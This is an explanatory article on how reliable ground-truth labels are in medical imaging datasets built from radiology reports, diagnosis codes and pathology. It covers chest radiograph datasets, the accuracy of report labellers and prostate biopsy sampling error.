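# Ground-truth label quality in medical imaging datasets built from clinical records, pathology and earlier readings

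## What a label claims and where it comes from

A medical imaging dataset is a collection of radiographs, scans or microscope slides in which each image has a label, a recorded answer such as "pneumothorax present" (air has leaked into the space around a lung). Developers train an AI model on labelled images, then test it by comparing its answers on other images with their labels. In both steps, the labels stand in for the truth about the patient. A label's target condition is the finding, disease or outcome it should record, and its reference standard is the method for deciding the answer. Many papers call the labels "ground truth", though they can be wrong.

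Most labels in the large datasets come from records made for other purposes. A radiologist wrote a report for a colleague, a hospital coded a stay for billing, a pathologist examined a biopsy, or a reader graded an image for an earlier study. Developers later reused these records as labels. How far they can trust a label depends on what happened to both the patient and the records along the way.

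### From symptoms to a row in a table

Suppose a 70-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with fever, a cough and shortness of breath. The doctor suspects pneumonia, enters it as a working diagnosis and orders a chest X-ray. A developer could take a label from that entry, but it would be a poor one. In *Diagnostic discordance and differential diagnoses of community-acquired pneumonia in the emergency department*, Simon, Fuge and colleagues (2026) followed 1,385 adults whom emergency doctors in Hannover had diagnosed with pneumonia. At discharge, 663 still had that diagnosis. The other 722 had a different one, most often another lung condition, heart trouble or a kidney problem. The confirmed share is therefore 48%, though the paper prints 52%, apparently because its two percentages were swapped. Hannover is a transplant centre with many unusual cases, and Simon and colleagues cite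 multicentre cohorts in which only about 12% of such diagnoses failed, so the failure rate elsewhere is probably lower. The discharge diagnosis is not definitive either. *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department*, a study of clinicians at the University of Utah, used it for comparison but called it an imperfect reference standard.

A chest radiograph is a flat image, so the heart, ribs and diaphragm hide part of the lungs. Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, paired 1,707 radiographs with computed tomography (CT), which builds a three-dimensional image. The two scans were done within two weeks of each other, or within two days for fast-changing findings. Of the 3,573 abnormalities that CT confirmed, 1,592 (44.6%) were not visible on the matching radiograph. The share ranged from 23% for pneumothorax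 to 75% for nodules. The study's rules account for part of this share, because they counted every nodule under 6 mm as invisible, along with other findings too slight to matter clinically.

Next, a radiologist reads the man's radiograph and writes a report for the doctor who ordered it. The report answers the doctor's question rather than listing everything visible in the image. *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (Oakden-Rayner, 2019) mentions the classic report that reads only "no change compared to previous".

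If the shadow on his lung is still there after a course of antibiotics, his doctors may suspect a tumour, and 26 of the Hannover patients did turn out to have new or advancing lung cancer. The doctors may then take a biopsy, a tissue sample for a pathologist to examine. The pathologist's diagnosis is usually the most reliable in the record, but a needle can miss the tumour. Doctors also mostly biopsy patients whose earlier tests looked suspicious, which distorts any dataset of biopsied patients (verification bias).

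When he goes home, the hospital assigns diagnosis codes to his stay. These codes cover the whole stay, so a developer cannot use them to determine which of his several radiographs showed an abnormality. According to *Comparing clinical assessments of pneumonia to bronchoalveolar lavage results*, codes and clinical notes may also fail to capture severe pneumonia or its cause.

Years later, a developer exports the archive, and a program called a report labeller converts the report text into labels, entering a 1 or a 0 in the "pneumonia" column. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a real report on a patient with lymphoma and fever, in which the radiologist concluded, "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia." (Consolidation is lung tissue in which fluid or pus has replaced the air.) The report labeller wrongly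 recorded pneumonia as present, even though the radiologist had clearly answered the doctor's sensible question.

### Why developers use old answers

Labels can come from the clinical records, pathology results and earlier expert readings that hospitals and research archives already hold. A report-derived label is taken from the text of a radiology report, and a pathology-confirmed label is based on examined tissue. The alternative is an image-derived label, which requires paying experts to read every image specifically to label it, and this is expensive. For VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese dataset that Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues (2026) describe in *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, three radiologists labelled each of 15,000 training images, a total of 45,000 readings. Labelling the 224,316 radiographs in the CheXpert dataset the same way would take about 673,000 readings. The online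 crowd workers who labelled the big collections of everyday photographs cost less but lack the medical training.

Archives are also attractive because of their age. One that goes back fifteen years already includes patients' later scans, operations and deaths, which a new labelling project could not collect quickly.

Labels from earlier expert readings can also change when the images are re-read, though they may seem safer than labels mined from text because someone looked at the image. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) had an independent panel re-read knee radiographs from a public arthritis archive on the usual scale from 0 (normal) to 4. Of 25 knees graded 0 in the archive, the panel moved 14 to grade 1 and five to grade 2 or higher. The panel gave higher grades overall, and the study could not rule out that the two groups of readers were simply using different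 thresholds.

Five public datasets appear again and again in this field.

| Dataset | Size | Origin | Source of the main labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 chest radiographs, 30,805 patients | US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center; released 2017 | Keyword program run on reports; 14 findings |
| CheXpert | 224,316 chest radiographs, 65,240 patients | Stanford Hospital, 2002–2017 | Rule-based program run on reports; 14 labels, each positive, negative or uncertain |
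| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest radiographs, 227,827 examinations | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston, 2011–2016 | Two programs run on reports; 14 labels |
| PadChest | More than 160,000 chest radiographs, about 67,000 patients | San Juan Hospital, Alicante, 2009–2017 | Physicians labelled 27% of the reports, a neural network the rest; 174 findings, 19 diagnoses |
| CT-RATE | 25,692 chest CT scans, 21,304 patients | A single centre | Text model trained on 1,000 hand-labelled reports; 18 abnormalities |

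Every one of these relies on report text. Even the hand-labelled part of *PadChest* (Bustos, Salinas and colleagues, 2019) was labelled by physicians reading reports, not radiographs. (The paper gives the number of images as 160,868 in one place and 168,861 in another.) *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) documents the processed release that contains the labels for MIMIC-CXR. *Generalist foundation models from a multimodal dataset for 3D computed tomography* (Hamamci, Er and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason for automating the labelling of CT-RATE, which is that manual annotation takes time and expertise. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) also includes a test set of 500 examinations that five radiologists labelled from the images.

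### Sign, disease or outcome

The entry "pneumonia = 1" can mean that a sign of pneumonia is visible on the radiograph or that the patient had pneumonia. In some datasets, a label records a later outcome, such as death within 30 days. These labels can differ for the same patient even when each is correct.

An early infection may not show on a radiograph, so a patient can have the disease without the sign. Blood, or fluid from a failing heart, can fill the same air spaces as an infection and look much the same on the image, so the sign can also appear when the disease is absent. A patient with pneumonia and an obvious shadow may recover within two weeks, in which case the outcome label is negative while the sign and disease labels are positive.

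*Diagnostic accuracy of C-reactive protein and procalcitonin in suspected community-acquired pneumonia adults* gives an idea of how often this happens. All 200 patients had both a radiograph and a CT scan. The radiograph showed a suspicious shadow in 127, and CT ruled out pneumonia in 16.5% of those. Of the 73 with no shadow on the radiograph, CT found one in 27%. Labels from the radiograph and from CT would therefore disagree for about 41 of the 200 patients. Some of these disagreements will be misreadings, but many will not. Even with CT, some diagnoses remained uncertain. On day 28 a committee reviewed all the evidence and called pneumonia definite in 98 patients, excluded in 71, and only possible or probable in 31.

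Irvin and colleagues acknowledged that pneumonia is a clinical diagnosis but still used it as an image label, to mark radiographs that suggested infection. Bustos and colleagues instead separated findings from diagnoses. They reasoned that findings are wholly observable in the image, while a diagnosis such as pneumonia also depends on blood tests, symptoms, examination and judgement. They concluded that a model given only the radiograph should not be expected to match doctors at diagnosing pneumonia.

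Oakden-Rayner went further and suggested that it may be better to label training images without the patient's history, because a model can learn only from the features in the image. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, found that radiologists who labelled radiographs this way often could not tell whether a shadow deserved a general name ("opacity") or a specific one ("consolidation"), a choice they normally make with help from the clinical context. The right choice of label depends on the tool's purpose. A tool for pointing out shadows to radiologists needs labels for signs, while one for advising doctors on antibiotics needs labels for disease. Neither kind of label shows that patients do better. Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2025), in *In the Picture*, call a dataset "always a proxy" because a model that detects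 cancer well in a dataset may not detect it earlier in practice or lower mortality.

### Measuring how good a label is

Suppose someone knew the true condition of 1,000 patients, which nobody does in practice, and compared it with the labels in a dataset. The numbers here are invented.

| | Pneumonia present | Pneumonia absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled positive | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Labelled negative | 20 | 810 | 830 |
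| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of cases that truly have the target condition (here 100 of 1,000, or 10%). Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases with a positive label (80 of 100, or 80%). Specificity is the share of truly negative cases with a negative label (810 of 900, or 90%). Positive predictive value is the share of positive labels that are correct (80 of 170, or 47%).

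When few patients have pneumonia, most positive labels can therefore be wrong even if sensitivity and specificity are respectable. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to evaluate diagnostic models (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026), stresses this effect of prevalence. If half of the 1,000 patients had pneumonia, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 400 correct positive labels and 50 false ones, a positive predictive value of 89%. The same measures apply to models and to human readers. *Accuracy of Lung Ultrasonography versus Chest Radiography* cites a study of 3,423 emergency patients in which radiograph reports had a sensitivity of 43.5% and a positive predictive value of 26.9% for opacities, with CT as the reference standard.

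Cohen's kappa measures how well two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would give:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With the truth as the second set, the labels agree with it in 890 of 1,000 cases, or 0.89. Chance agreement, calculated from the totals, is 0.17 × 0.10 for both positive plus 0.83 × 0.90 for both negative, which makes 0.764. Kappa is then 0.126 / 0.236, or 0.53. The correction for chance matters because a labeller who called everybody healthy would agree with the truth in 900 cases, more than these labels do, but would have a kappa of 0.

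Measured kappa values can be very low. In *Accuracy of the diagnosis of pneumonia in Canadian pediatric emergency departments*, treating doctors diagnosed typical bacterial pneumonia in 126 of 247 children and an expert panel in 44, with a kappa of 0.15 for bacterial pneumonia. Agreement is not always higher for signs visible on an image. On a weighted kappa that allows for "uncertain" answers, two consultant radiologists in the study by Fytas and colleagues reached 0.67 for fluid around the lung but only 0.15 for atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue. The low agreement on atelectasis is evidence against the idea that findings are wholly observable.

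The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) applies to models that give each case a score. It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. The table has 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, and a model with an AUC of 0.85 ranks 76,500 of them correctly if no scores tie. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Unlike positive predictive value, AUC does not change with prevalence, as long as the distribution of scores within each group stays the same.

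The 110 wrong labels in the table are label noise, the difference between the recorded labels and the true state. With random noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong. With class-dependent noise, that chance depends on the true answer, as it does here: 20% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it are mislabeled. With case-dependent noise, the chance also varies between patients in the same class, as it would if the 20 missed pneumonias were mostly early or faint ones. Finding that out requires looking at the images, because the table doesn't show it.

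### How an error reaches a patient

Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, checked 50 images for each label in ChestX-ray14. The "pneumothorax" label was correct for 90% of the images that carried it. But 80% of the pneumothorax cases showed a chest drain, a tube that lets trapped air out, and many of these had no other visible feature of the condition, presumably because the treatment had worked. Among the cases without a drain, only 60% of the labels were correct.

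A model learns whatever predicts its labels, and in such a dataset drains predict them well. If the 80% figure held throughout, a model that recognised only drains would find four in five of the labelled cases. It would miss every patient who has a pneumothorax but no drain yet, and these are the patients who need to be flagged. Because drains are just as common in test images from the same dataset, testing on those images would not expose the fault, a problem Oakden-Rayner calls failing silently.

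The invented table shows how misleading a test against faulty labels can be. A model that reproduced every label, including the 110 errors, would score 100% on sensitivity and specificity against those labels. A model that was right about all 1,000 patients would appear to have a sensitivity of 47%, because the 90 healthy people labelled ill would count as missed cases. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) makes the same point about bone marrow cells. A model with 94% accuracy against expert labels does not necessarily match clinical reality 94% of the time, because the experts apply slightly different versions of an unwritten standard.

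Bad labels can also change which model scores best. Fytas and colleagues ranked the same models twice on 650 chest examinations, once against labels from the images and once against labels from the reports. The two rankings were nearly the same for fluid around the lung. They differed much more for atelectasis among models that combine image and text and had extra training on local data. The rank correlation there was about 0.21, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A hospital choosing among those models for atelectasis could pick a different one depending on which labels it used.

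## Taking labels from radiology reports and diagnosis codes

To turn a radiology report into labels, a person or program has to decide up to four things about each finding: whether the report mentions it, whether the radiologist ruled it out, how sure the radiologist was, and what to record if it isn't mentioned. Here is a short invented report on the man with fever and a cough.

> Indication: Fever and cough. Pneumonia?
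>
> Findings: The heart is mildly enlarged. There is an opacity at the left base. The right pleural space is clear.
>
> Impression: Left basal opacity, likely atelectasis, pneumonia not excluded. Left effusion has decreased. No pneumothorax.

### From sentences to labels

The program first searches for mentions, using a list of words and phrases for each finding. "Effusion", for example, counts as a mention of pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. The result depends on which part of the report the program searches. Radiologists describe the image under "Findings" and put their conclusions under "Impression". The report labeller built for CheXpert searches only the Impression, so it would miss this man's enlarged heart (cardiomegaly). A program that searches the whole report would also count "pneumonia" in the first line as a mention, although it is only the referring doctor's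 question.

A labeling program also has to recognize negation. "No pneumothorax" is easy because "no" comes right before the finding. But radiologists also rule out findings by describing something as normal, and *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) gives "pleural spaces are clear" as an example. The sentence about this man's right pleural space rules out an effusion on that side without using the word "effusion", so a program that looks for mentions of findings has nothing to negate. Matsuo and colleagues describe another difficult case, "removal of a tracheal tube", which means that the tube is gone. Newer text models handle this better than older ones.

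Then the program has to estimate how sure the radiologist was. *UR²-MLLM* (2026) searched 276,778 MIMIC-CXR reports for 35 hedging terms and found 155,542 uses, or 0.56 per report. "Likely", "may" and "appears" made up almost half. But a hedging word does not always mean the finding is uncertain. A radiologist who writes that the heart "appears grossly within normal limits" usually means it is normal.

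A radiologist may not mention a finding at all, as with fractures in this report. *CLEAR* (2025) points out that the "unmentioned" category in MIMIC-CXR overlaps heavily with "negative", because radiologists often do not write down what they did not see. How much a developer can infer from an omission also varies by finding. In *BRAX, Brazilian labeled chest x-ray dataset*, Reis, de Paiva and colleagues (2022) adapted the CheXpert labeller to Portuguese for 40,967 radiographs from a hospital where radiologists write from templates. Pleural effusion has an explicit negative label on 77% of the images. Pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) has 50 positive labels and no negative ones, so the labels on the other 40,917 images don't show whether the radiologist considered it.

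Applied to the Impression of the invented report, the four decisions produce these labels:

| Finding | Relevant words | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | "Left basal opacity" | Positive |
| Pleural effusion | "Left effusion has decreased" | Positive |
| Atelectasis | "likely atelectasis" | Uncertain |
| Pneumonia | "pneumonia not excluded" | Uncertain |
| Pneumothorax | "No pneumothorax" | Negative |
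| Cardiomegaly | None in the Impression | Blank |
| Fracture | None | Blank |

Most image models train on only positive and negative labels, so developers have to convert or drop the rest. They usually turn blanks into negatives, which labels this man's heart as normal. Practice differs more for uncertain labels. Fytas and colleagues left them out. *Automated chest X-ray disease screening using large language models* told GPT-4o to count "possible", "likely" and "cannot exclude" as disease. The same report could therefore be a positive example of pneumonia in one dataset and absent from another. The effect of this choice also depends on who wrote the report. According to *CLEAR*, more conservative radiologists lean towards "uncertain" even when the finding is probably there.

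Kreutzer, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development*, tested whether the handling of uncertain labels affects model performance. They used GPT-4o to label German reports on radiographs of the collarbone, elbow and thumb, then trained each image model twice, once with uncertain labels as positive and once as negative. The AUCs did not differ significantly, and for the elbow both versions averaged 0.80. But only about one training label in 200 was uncertain, so the two versions were trained on nearly identical labels. GPT-4o also overlooked much of the uncertainty, flagging only 147 of the 238 test-set reports that contained uncertain findings. The result is reassuring for elbow fractures but is weak evidence about chest radiographs, where radiologists hedge far more.

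### How accurate report labellers are

Early report labellers used hand-written rules. NegEx matched simple text patterns that signal negation. NegBio, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) used for ChestX-ray14, added grammatical analysis and some handling of uncertainty, and the CheXpert labeller refined both. CheXbert replaced the rules with a BERT text model trained first on the output of an existing labeller and then on reports labelled by experts. More recently, developers have turned to large language models, either instructing a general model or training a smaller one for the task.

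Most of these studies report an F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × positive predictive value / (sensitivity + positive predictive value)

Reis and colleagues scored each step of their rules separately, on 1,000 reports that two radiologists had checked. For pleural effusion, the rules scored 0.93 on detecting mentions, 0.99 on negation and only 0.31 on uncertainty. For lung opacity, the scores were 0.93, 0.40 and 0.20. Some of the low scores are based on only a few reports, and the rules scored 0.91 on uncertain mentions of cardiomegaly.

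Two recent studies compared all three kinds of labeller on the same reports. In *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies*, Abdullah and Kim (2025) trained a version of the language model Qwen with about 0.5 billion parameters. In *ChestPheNoT*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained one with 3 billion parameters on 22,000 reports that CheXbert had labelled.

| Test reports | Study | CheXpert rules | CheXbert | Trained language model |
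|---|---|---|---|---|
| 687 from MIMIC-CXR | Abdullah and Kim | 0.886 | 0.905 | 0.901 |
| 685 of the same reports | Yu and colleagues | 0.836 | 0.881 | 0.842 |
| 350 from MIMIC-CXR, different label definitions | Yu and colleagues | 0.709 | 0.801 | 0.813 |
| 200 from the NIH, different label definitions | Yu and colleagues | 0.786 | 0.826 | 0.846 |

The top two rows cover nearly the same reports, yet the CheXpert rules score 0.05 lower in one than in the other. Abdullah and Kim averaged over all levels of certainty, while Yu and colleagues counted only findings marked present. A developer can compare labellers' scores within a row, but not scores from different studies.

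The CheXpert rules and CheXbert did worse on both sets that used different label definitions, while the trained language model did worse on one and about as well on the other. Uncertain findings were again the hardest to label. When CheXbert classified findings as present, absent or uncertain, its average F1 was 0.95 on the 685 reports and 0.57 on the NIH reports, partly because the annotators of the NIH reports defined uncertainty more broadly.

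Language models do not always produce better labels than rules. In Yu and colleagues' study, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, given instructions and one worked example but no further training, scored between 0.71 and 0.72 on the three sets, below the 2019 CheXpert rules on two of them. Larger or newer models do much better. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (Yamagishi, 2026), GPT-5.4's labels for the CT-RATE reports agreed with the existing ones 96.4% of the time.

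*Who labels best?* (Fink, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores, for extracting 14 items from each of 2,923 CT reports on pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung's arteries. Rules alone reached an F1 of 0.81, eight radiologists together reached 0.92, and the best language models reached 0.98. A combined method that used a language model only where the rules failed reached 0.99 and took 1.0 hour, compared with 32.2 hours for the radiologists. The reports came from a structured template, which makes them easier to extract items from than free text. The study also treated the rules' output as correct wherever it fitted the template, so the combined method could lose points only on the 1.9% of entries where the rules had failed. This probably raised its score only slightly, because an audit of 400 accepted entries found no errors by the rules.

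Accuracy per label can also hide how many reports contain an error. In the study by Kreutzer and colleagues, GPT-4o got 98.6% of labels right, but each report had 25 to 29 labels, and between 71% and 86% of reports had every label right.

### When the report does not match the image

All of these scores measure how well labels match the report text. A label can match the text and still be wrong about the image, because the radiologist left something out, knew something the image does not show, or made a mistake. A developer who wants image labels therefore has to test a labeller against both the reports and the images. *Deep learning to automate the labelling of head MRI datasets* did this by comparing its labeller's output with expert labels from the reports and, for a subset, from the scans. An earlier study of more than 5,000 head MRI reports, *Labelling imaging datasets on the basis of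 neuroradiology reports* (2020), found that labels taken from reports were very accurate for "normal" and "abnormal" but often less accurate than labels taken from the images for specific findings.

*VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) compared labels from chest radiograph reports with labels from the images, using a radiologist rather than a program to label the reports. The radiologist read the Impression sections for the 500 examinations in the CheXpert test set without seeing the images, and these labels were compared with those five radiologists had assigned from the images. Averaged over eight findings, kappa was 0.31 if every uncertain label was counted as wrong and 0.43 if every one was counted as right. For atelectasis, the same two assumptions gave kappas of −0.01 and 0.46.

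The next table follows from the paper's counts of disagreements, with uncertain labels given the benefit of the doubt.

| Finding | Positive on the image | Share of these also positive in the report | Share of positive report labels that the image confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 104 | 89% | 59% |
| Support devices (tubes, pacemakers) | 261 | 80% | 94% |
| Pulmonary oedema | 78 | 67% | 51% |
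| Lung opacity | 264 | 62% | 77% |
| Atelectasis | 153 | 51% | 72% |
| Cardiomegaly | 151 | 33% | 77% |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 253 | 12% | 86% |

The worst row is mostly an artefact of differing labelling instructions. "Enlarged cardiomediastinum" means that the outline of the heart and the centre of the chest is too wide, so it includes cardiomegaly. The radiologist labelling the reports had instructions to mark only the most specific finding and leave the broader one blank, while the radiologists labelling the images judged each finding separately. Many of the missing lung opacities have the same cause, since atelectasis and oedema both count as opacities. Developers can fix this disagreement by marking the broader label positive whenever a narrower one is positive.

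Cardiomegaly labels are harder to correct. Intensive care patients have repeated radiographs, and radiologists often stop mentioning an enlarged heart that has not changed. In other reports, the enlarged heart was mentioned in the Findings but not in the Impression, so the radiologist labelling the reports never saw the mention. In their review *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat (2021) add that radiologists tend to leave out borderline findings and ones that call for no action.

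For effusion and oedema, most disagreements were cases where the report was positive and the image label negative (65 for effusion and 49 for oedema). Radiologists who had the earlier films carried the diagnosis forward in phrases such as "decreased pulmonary edema", while the five who saw only the current image did not see enough to diagnose it. The image readers were not necessarily right, because a little fluid that was clearly visible yesterday may well still be there today. Some of the remaining disagreements were ordinary mistakes, including an effusion that the reporting radiologist missed.

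Jain and colleagues then trained a report labeller, VisualCheXbert, to predict what a radiologist would see in the image. They had no image labels for hundreds of thousands of radiographs, so they used an image model trained on CheXpert to label MIMIC-CXR. They then trained BERT to predict the image model's output from the report text, and a final step combined the scores for all 14 findings. The average F1 against the image labels rose from 0.54 with the CheXpert labeller to 0.68. Much of this gain came from enlarged cardiomediastinum, without which the average improvement is about 0.08. Effusion and oedema hardly changed.

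When a report does not mention the heart, VisualCheXbert's label for heart size is only a guess based on the rest of the text. Such labels may be right on average, but they are not observations of that patient's heart.

Findings left out of reports also limit what a better labeller can achieve. In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists review CheXpert images and then checked whether the reports mentioned the findings they saw. The reports left out 11.3% of pleural effusions (16 of 142), 38.2% of atelectasis (21 of 55) and 43.8% of enlarged hearts (14 of 32). The samples are small, and the study counted a finding as present if either radiologist thought it at least probable, which raises the omission rates.

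If the cardiomegaly figure is accurate, reports mention about 56% of enlarged hearts. A labeller that catches 90% of those mentions would give labels with a sensitivity of about 50% (0.9 × 0.56). A perfect labeller would only raise that to 56%, so improving the labeller helps very little here.

Kobayashi and colleagues also asked whether reports omitted findings at random. For effusion and atelectasis, images whose reports omitted the finding looked much like those whose reports mentioned it. For cardiomegaly, the two groups differed significantly, so the label noise depends on the case. The team's training method assumes random omission, and it recovered no more of the omitted cardiomegaly cases than the same training without the correction.

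### An audit of cardiomegaly labels in MIMIC-CXR

In *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues, 2026), radiologists in Colombia reviewed 2,160 MIMIC-CXR examinations and found cardiomegaly in 1,080. The dataset's labels were positive for only 14 of those 1,080, a sensitivity of 1.3%, even with uncertain labels counted as positive. The CheXpert and NegBio labellers gave identical results. Kappa was 0.01 for cardiomegaly, 0.12 for atelectasis and 0.32 for pleural effusion.

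The team went back to the reports for the 1,066 misses. In 55, the radiologist had explicitly ruled out cardiomegaly. The other 1,011 (94.8%) did not mention it. Of these, 979 were labelled "No Finding", which a labeller assigns when the report mentions no abnormality, and 32 described other problems but not the heart. The labellers had mostly processed the text correctly.

Omission may not be the whole explanation, however. Where the label is blank, the Boston radiologist may have seen a large heart and left it out of the report, or may have judged the heart normal. If the Colombian radiologists used a lower threshold for cardiomegaly, some of the 1,011 are disagreements about the image.

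The rates also do not apply to MIMIC-CXR as a whole. The audit covered only standing-type radiographs taken from back to front with fixed equipment, from inpatients who never went to intensive care. Of the 2,160 examinations, 1,998 (92.5%) were labelled "No Finding". An examination with that label cannot also have a positive label for cardiomegaly, so the sensitivity was bound to be close to zero. Among the 101 patients with cardiomegaly whose examinations were not labelled "No Finding", 14 (14%) had a positive cardiomegaly label. The corresponding figure was 33% in the CheXpert test set, which had many more sick patients.

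The finding that nearly half of the "No Finding" examinations (979 of 1,998) showed cardiomegaly needs the same care, because about half the sample had an enlarged heart by design. The team took every positive case from a pool of 14,200 examinations and matched them with a similar number of negatives. If the 1,080 positives in the sample were all the positives in the pool, about 7.6% of the pool had cardiomegaly. If, in addition, the unmatched negatives were labeled "No Finding" as often as the matched ones, about 7% of the pool's "No Finding" examinations showed cardiomegaly, rather than 49%.

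The audit probably made the labels look better than they were, because the Colombian radiologists read each report along with the images, which would tend to bias their answers towards the report. The audit supports a narrower conclusion than its headline number suggests, but it is still useful. In patients whose reports look normal, "No Finding" is poor evidence that the heart is a normal size. A developer building a cardiomegaly model from such reports should have the images read.

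### Why diagnosis codes are worse for labelling images

Hospitals assign International Classification of Diseases (ICD) codes mainly for billing, which doesn't require a complete list of what the images showed. Bui, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies*, cite evidence that even the most frequent codes in MIMIC-III, an older set of hospital records, are under-recorded by up to 35%. Choosing a code also takes judgement. In *Automated vs. manual coding of neuroimaging reports via natural language processing*, three neuroradiologists and another physician each picked the best code for 645 phrases from the same 200 reports. Agreement between pairs ranged from 0.39 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

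*The development of a novel natural language processing tool* comes closest to directly testing codes as imaging labels. It compared pneumonia codes with expert review of 1,350 reports on children's chest radiographs. The reviewers found pneumonia in 185 reports, while 205 of the visits had a pneumonia code. Of the reports showing pneumonia, 69.2% came from visits with a pneumonia code, and 62.1% of the coded visits had a report that supported the code. (The paper calls these two figures specificity and negative predictive value, but the counts fit only if positive and negative cases were swapped.) A child can have pneumonia with a clear radiograph, so not every mismatch is a coding error. But as image labels, more than a third of the positive codes would be wrong.

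Codes did better in *Classifying COVID-19 hospitalizations in epidemiology cohort studies*, which compared them with diagnoses that reviewers had made from the records. Codes for COVID-19 pneumonia had a sensitivity of 84% and a positive predictive value of 97%. But almost four in five of these patients had pneumonia, compared with about one in seven of the children, and higher prevalence by itself raises the predictive value. Accuracy also varied by disease, and only 33% of the codes for heart attack caused by COVID-19 matched the reviewers' diagnoses.

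These studies matched each code to the right hospital stay, but developers do not always do so. Bui and colleagues traced the labels in a published set of 29,083 MIMIC-CXR radiographs from 10,479 patients, built by searching the titles of diagnosis codes for keywords. Each patient's labels came from a single hospital stay and were copied to all of that patient's radiographs, including some taken years apart. The labels came from the radiograph's own stay in 36.0% of cases, from an earlier stay in about 32%, and from a later one in another 32%, so a healed fracture or a cancer that had not yet appeared could become the label for a normal image. Using the codes from the right stay changed at least one label on 36.8% of the radiographs.

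The keywords caused further errors. For "lung cancer", the search matched any code title containing "malignant neoplasm", whatever the organ, and only 14.4% of the patients labelled positive had a cancer that started in the lung or its airways. Of the patients labelled positive for tuberculosis, 11.1% had a tuberculosis diagnosis, and most of the others had a code for a skin-test reaction or a past infection. The most common match for "fracture" was a code for osteoporosis "without current pathological fracture". Report labellers make the same negation error. Positive labels for pneumonia were correct much more often, at 89.5%.

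Copying labels between radiographs also made the labels far too easy to predict. The original benchmark split the radiographs at random, so 76.9% of the test radiographs came from patients who also had radiographs in the data used to develop the models, with identical labels and clinical measurements. Bui and colleagues built a lookup table that found a patient's measurements in the development data and copied the label. It scored 0.717 on F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to sensitivity, while the best trained model scored 0.737. On patients absent from the development data, the leading type of model did slightly worse than labeling every patient positive.

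Bui and colleagues rebuilt the labels using only diagnosis codes from the hospital stay in which each radiograph was taken, and removed codes for past disease, screening and other organs. The share of radiographs labelled "lung cancer" fell from 26.8% to 3.5%. The rebuilt labels still cover the whole stay, so if a patient developed pneumonia on the fifth day, a clear radiograph from the first day is labelled positive for pneumonia.

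## Using pathology to confirm labels

A pathologist's diagnosis avoids many of the problems with reports and codes because it is based on the tissue itself. But it describes a piece of tissue, and a developer needs a label for an image. For the diagnosis to provide a correct label, a doctor has to decide to do a biopsy, the needle has to reach the diseased tissue, and the pathologist has to recognise the disease. Someone then has to enter the diagnosis in the right column of a table and link it to the right lesion on the right scan.

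Prostate cancer is a good example because researchers have measured most of these steps. A man with a raised blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein from the prostate, usually has a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan. A radiologist scores suspicious areas from 1 to 5 on the PI-RADS scale, and a score of 3 or more normally leads to a biopsy. The pathologist grades any cancer from 1 to 5. Grade 1 cancers carry a low risk, so the target condition in most datasets is "clinically significant" cancer, which usually means grade 2 or higher.

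### Cancers the needle misses

The older standard prostate biopsy takes 10 to 12 thin cores of tissue under ultrasound, which does not show where a cancer is. Ahmed, El-Shater Bosaily and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic accuracy of multi-parametric MRI and TRUS biopsy in prostate cancer (PROMIS)*, compared this biopsy with template mapping, a biopsy under anaesthetic that takes a core every 5 mm across the whole prostate. All 576 men in the analysis had an MRI scan and both biopsies, and the pathologists reading one biopsy did not know the result of the other.

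| | Significant cancer on mapping | No significant cancer on mapping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard biopsy positive | 111 | 13 | 124 |
| Standard biopsy negative | 119 | 333 | 452 |
| Total | 230 | 346 | 576 |

The standard biopsy found 111 of the 230 significant cancers, a sensitivity of 48%. In a dataset labeled from this biopsy, 119 of the 452 negative labels (26%) would be wrong. A model that agreed with the mapping biopsy about every man would appear to have 119 false positives and a specificity of 74%.

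Mapping misses cancers too. In 13 men, only the standard biopsy found significant cancer. The trial's analysis plan gave mapping precedence, so these men count as false positives in the table, although a biopsy is very unlikely to find cancer that isn't there. If all 13 cancers were real and significant, mapping found at most 230 of 243, or 95%. Ahmed and colleagues had also estimated its sensitivity at 95%.

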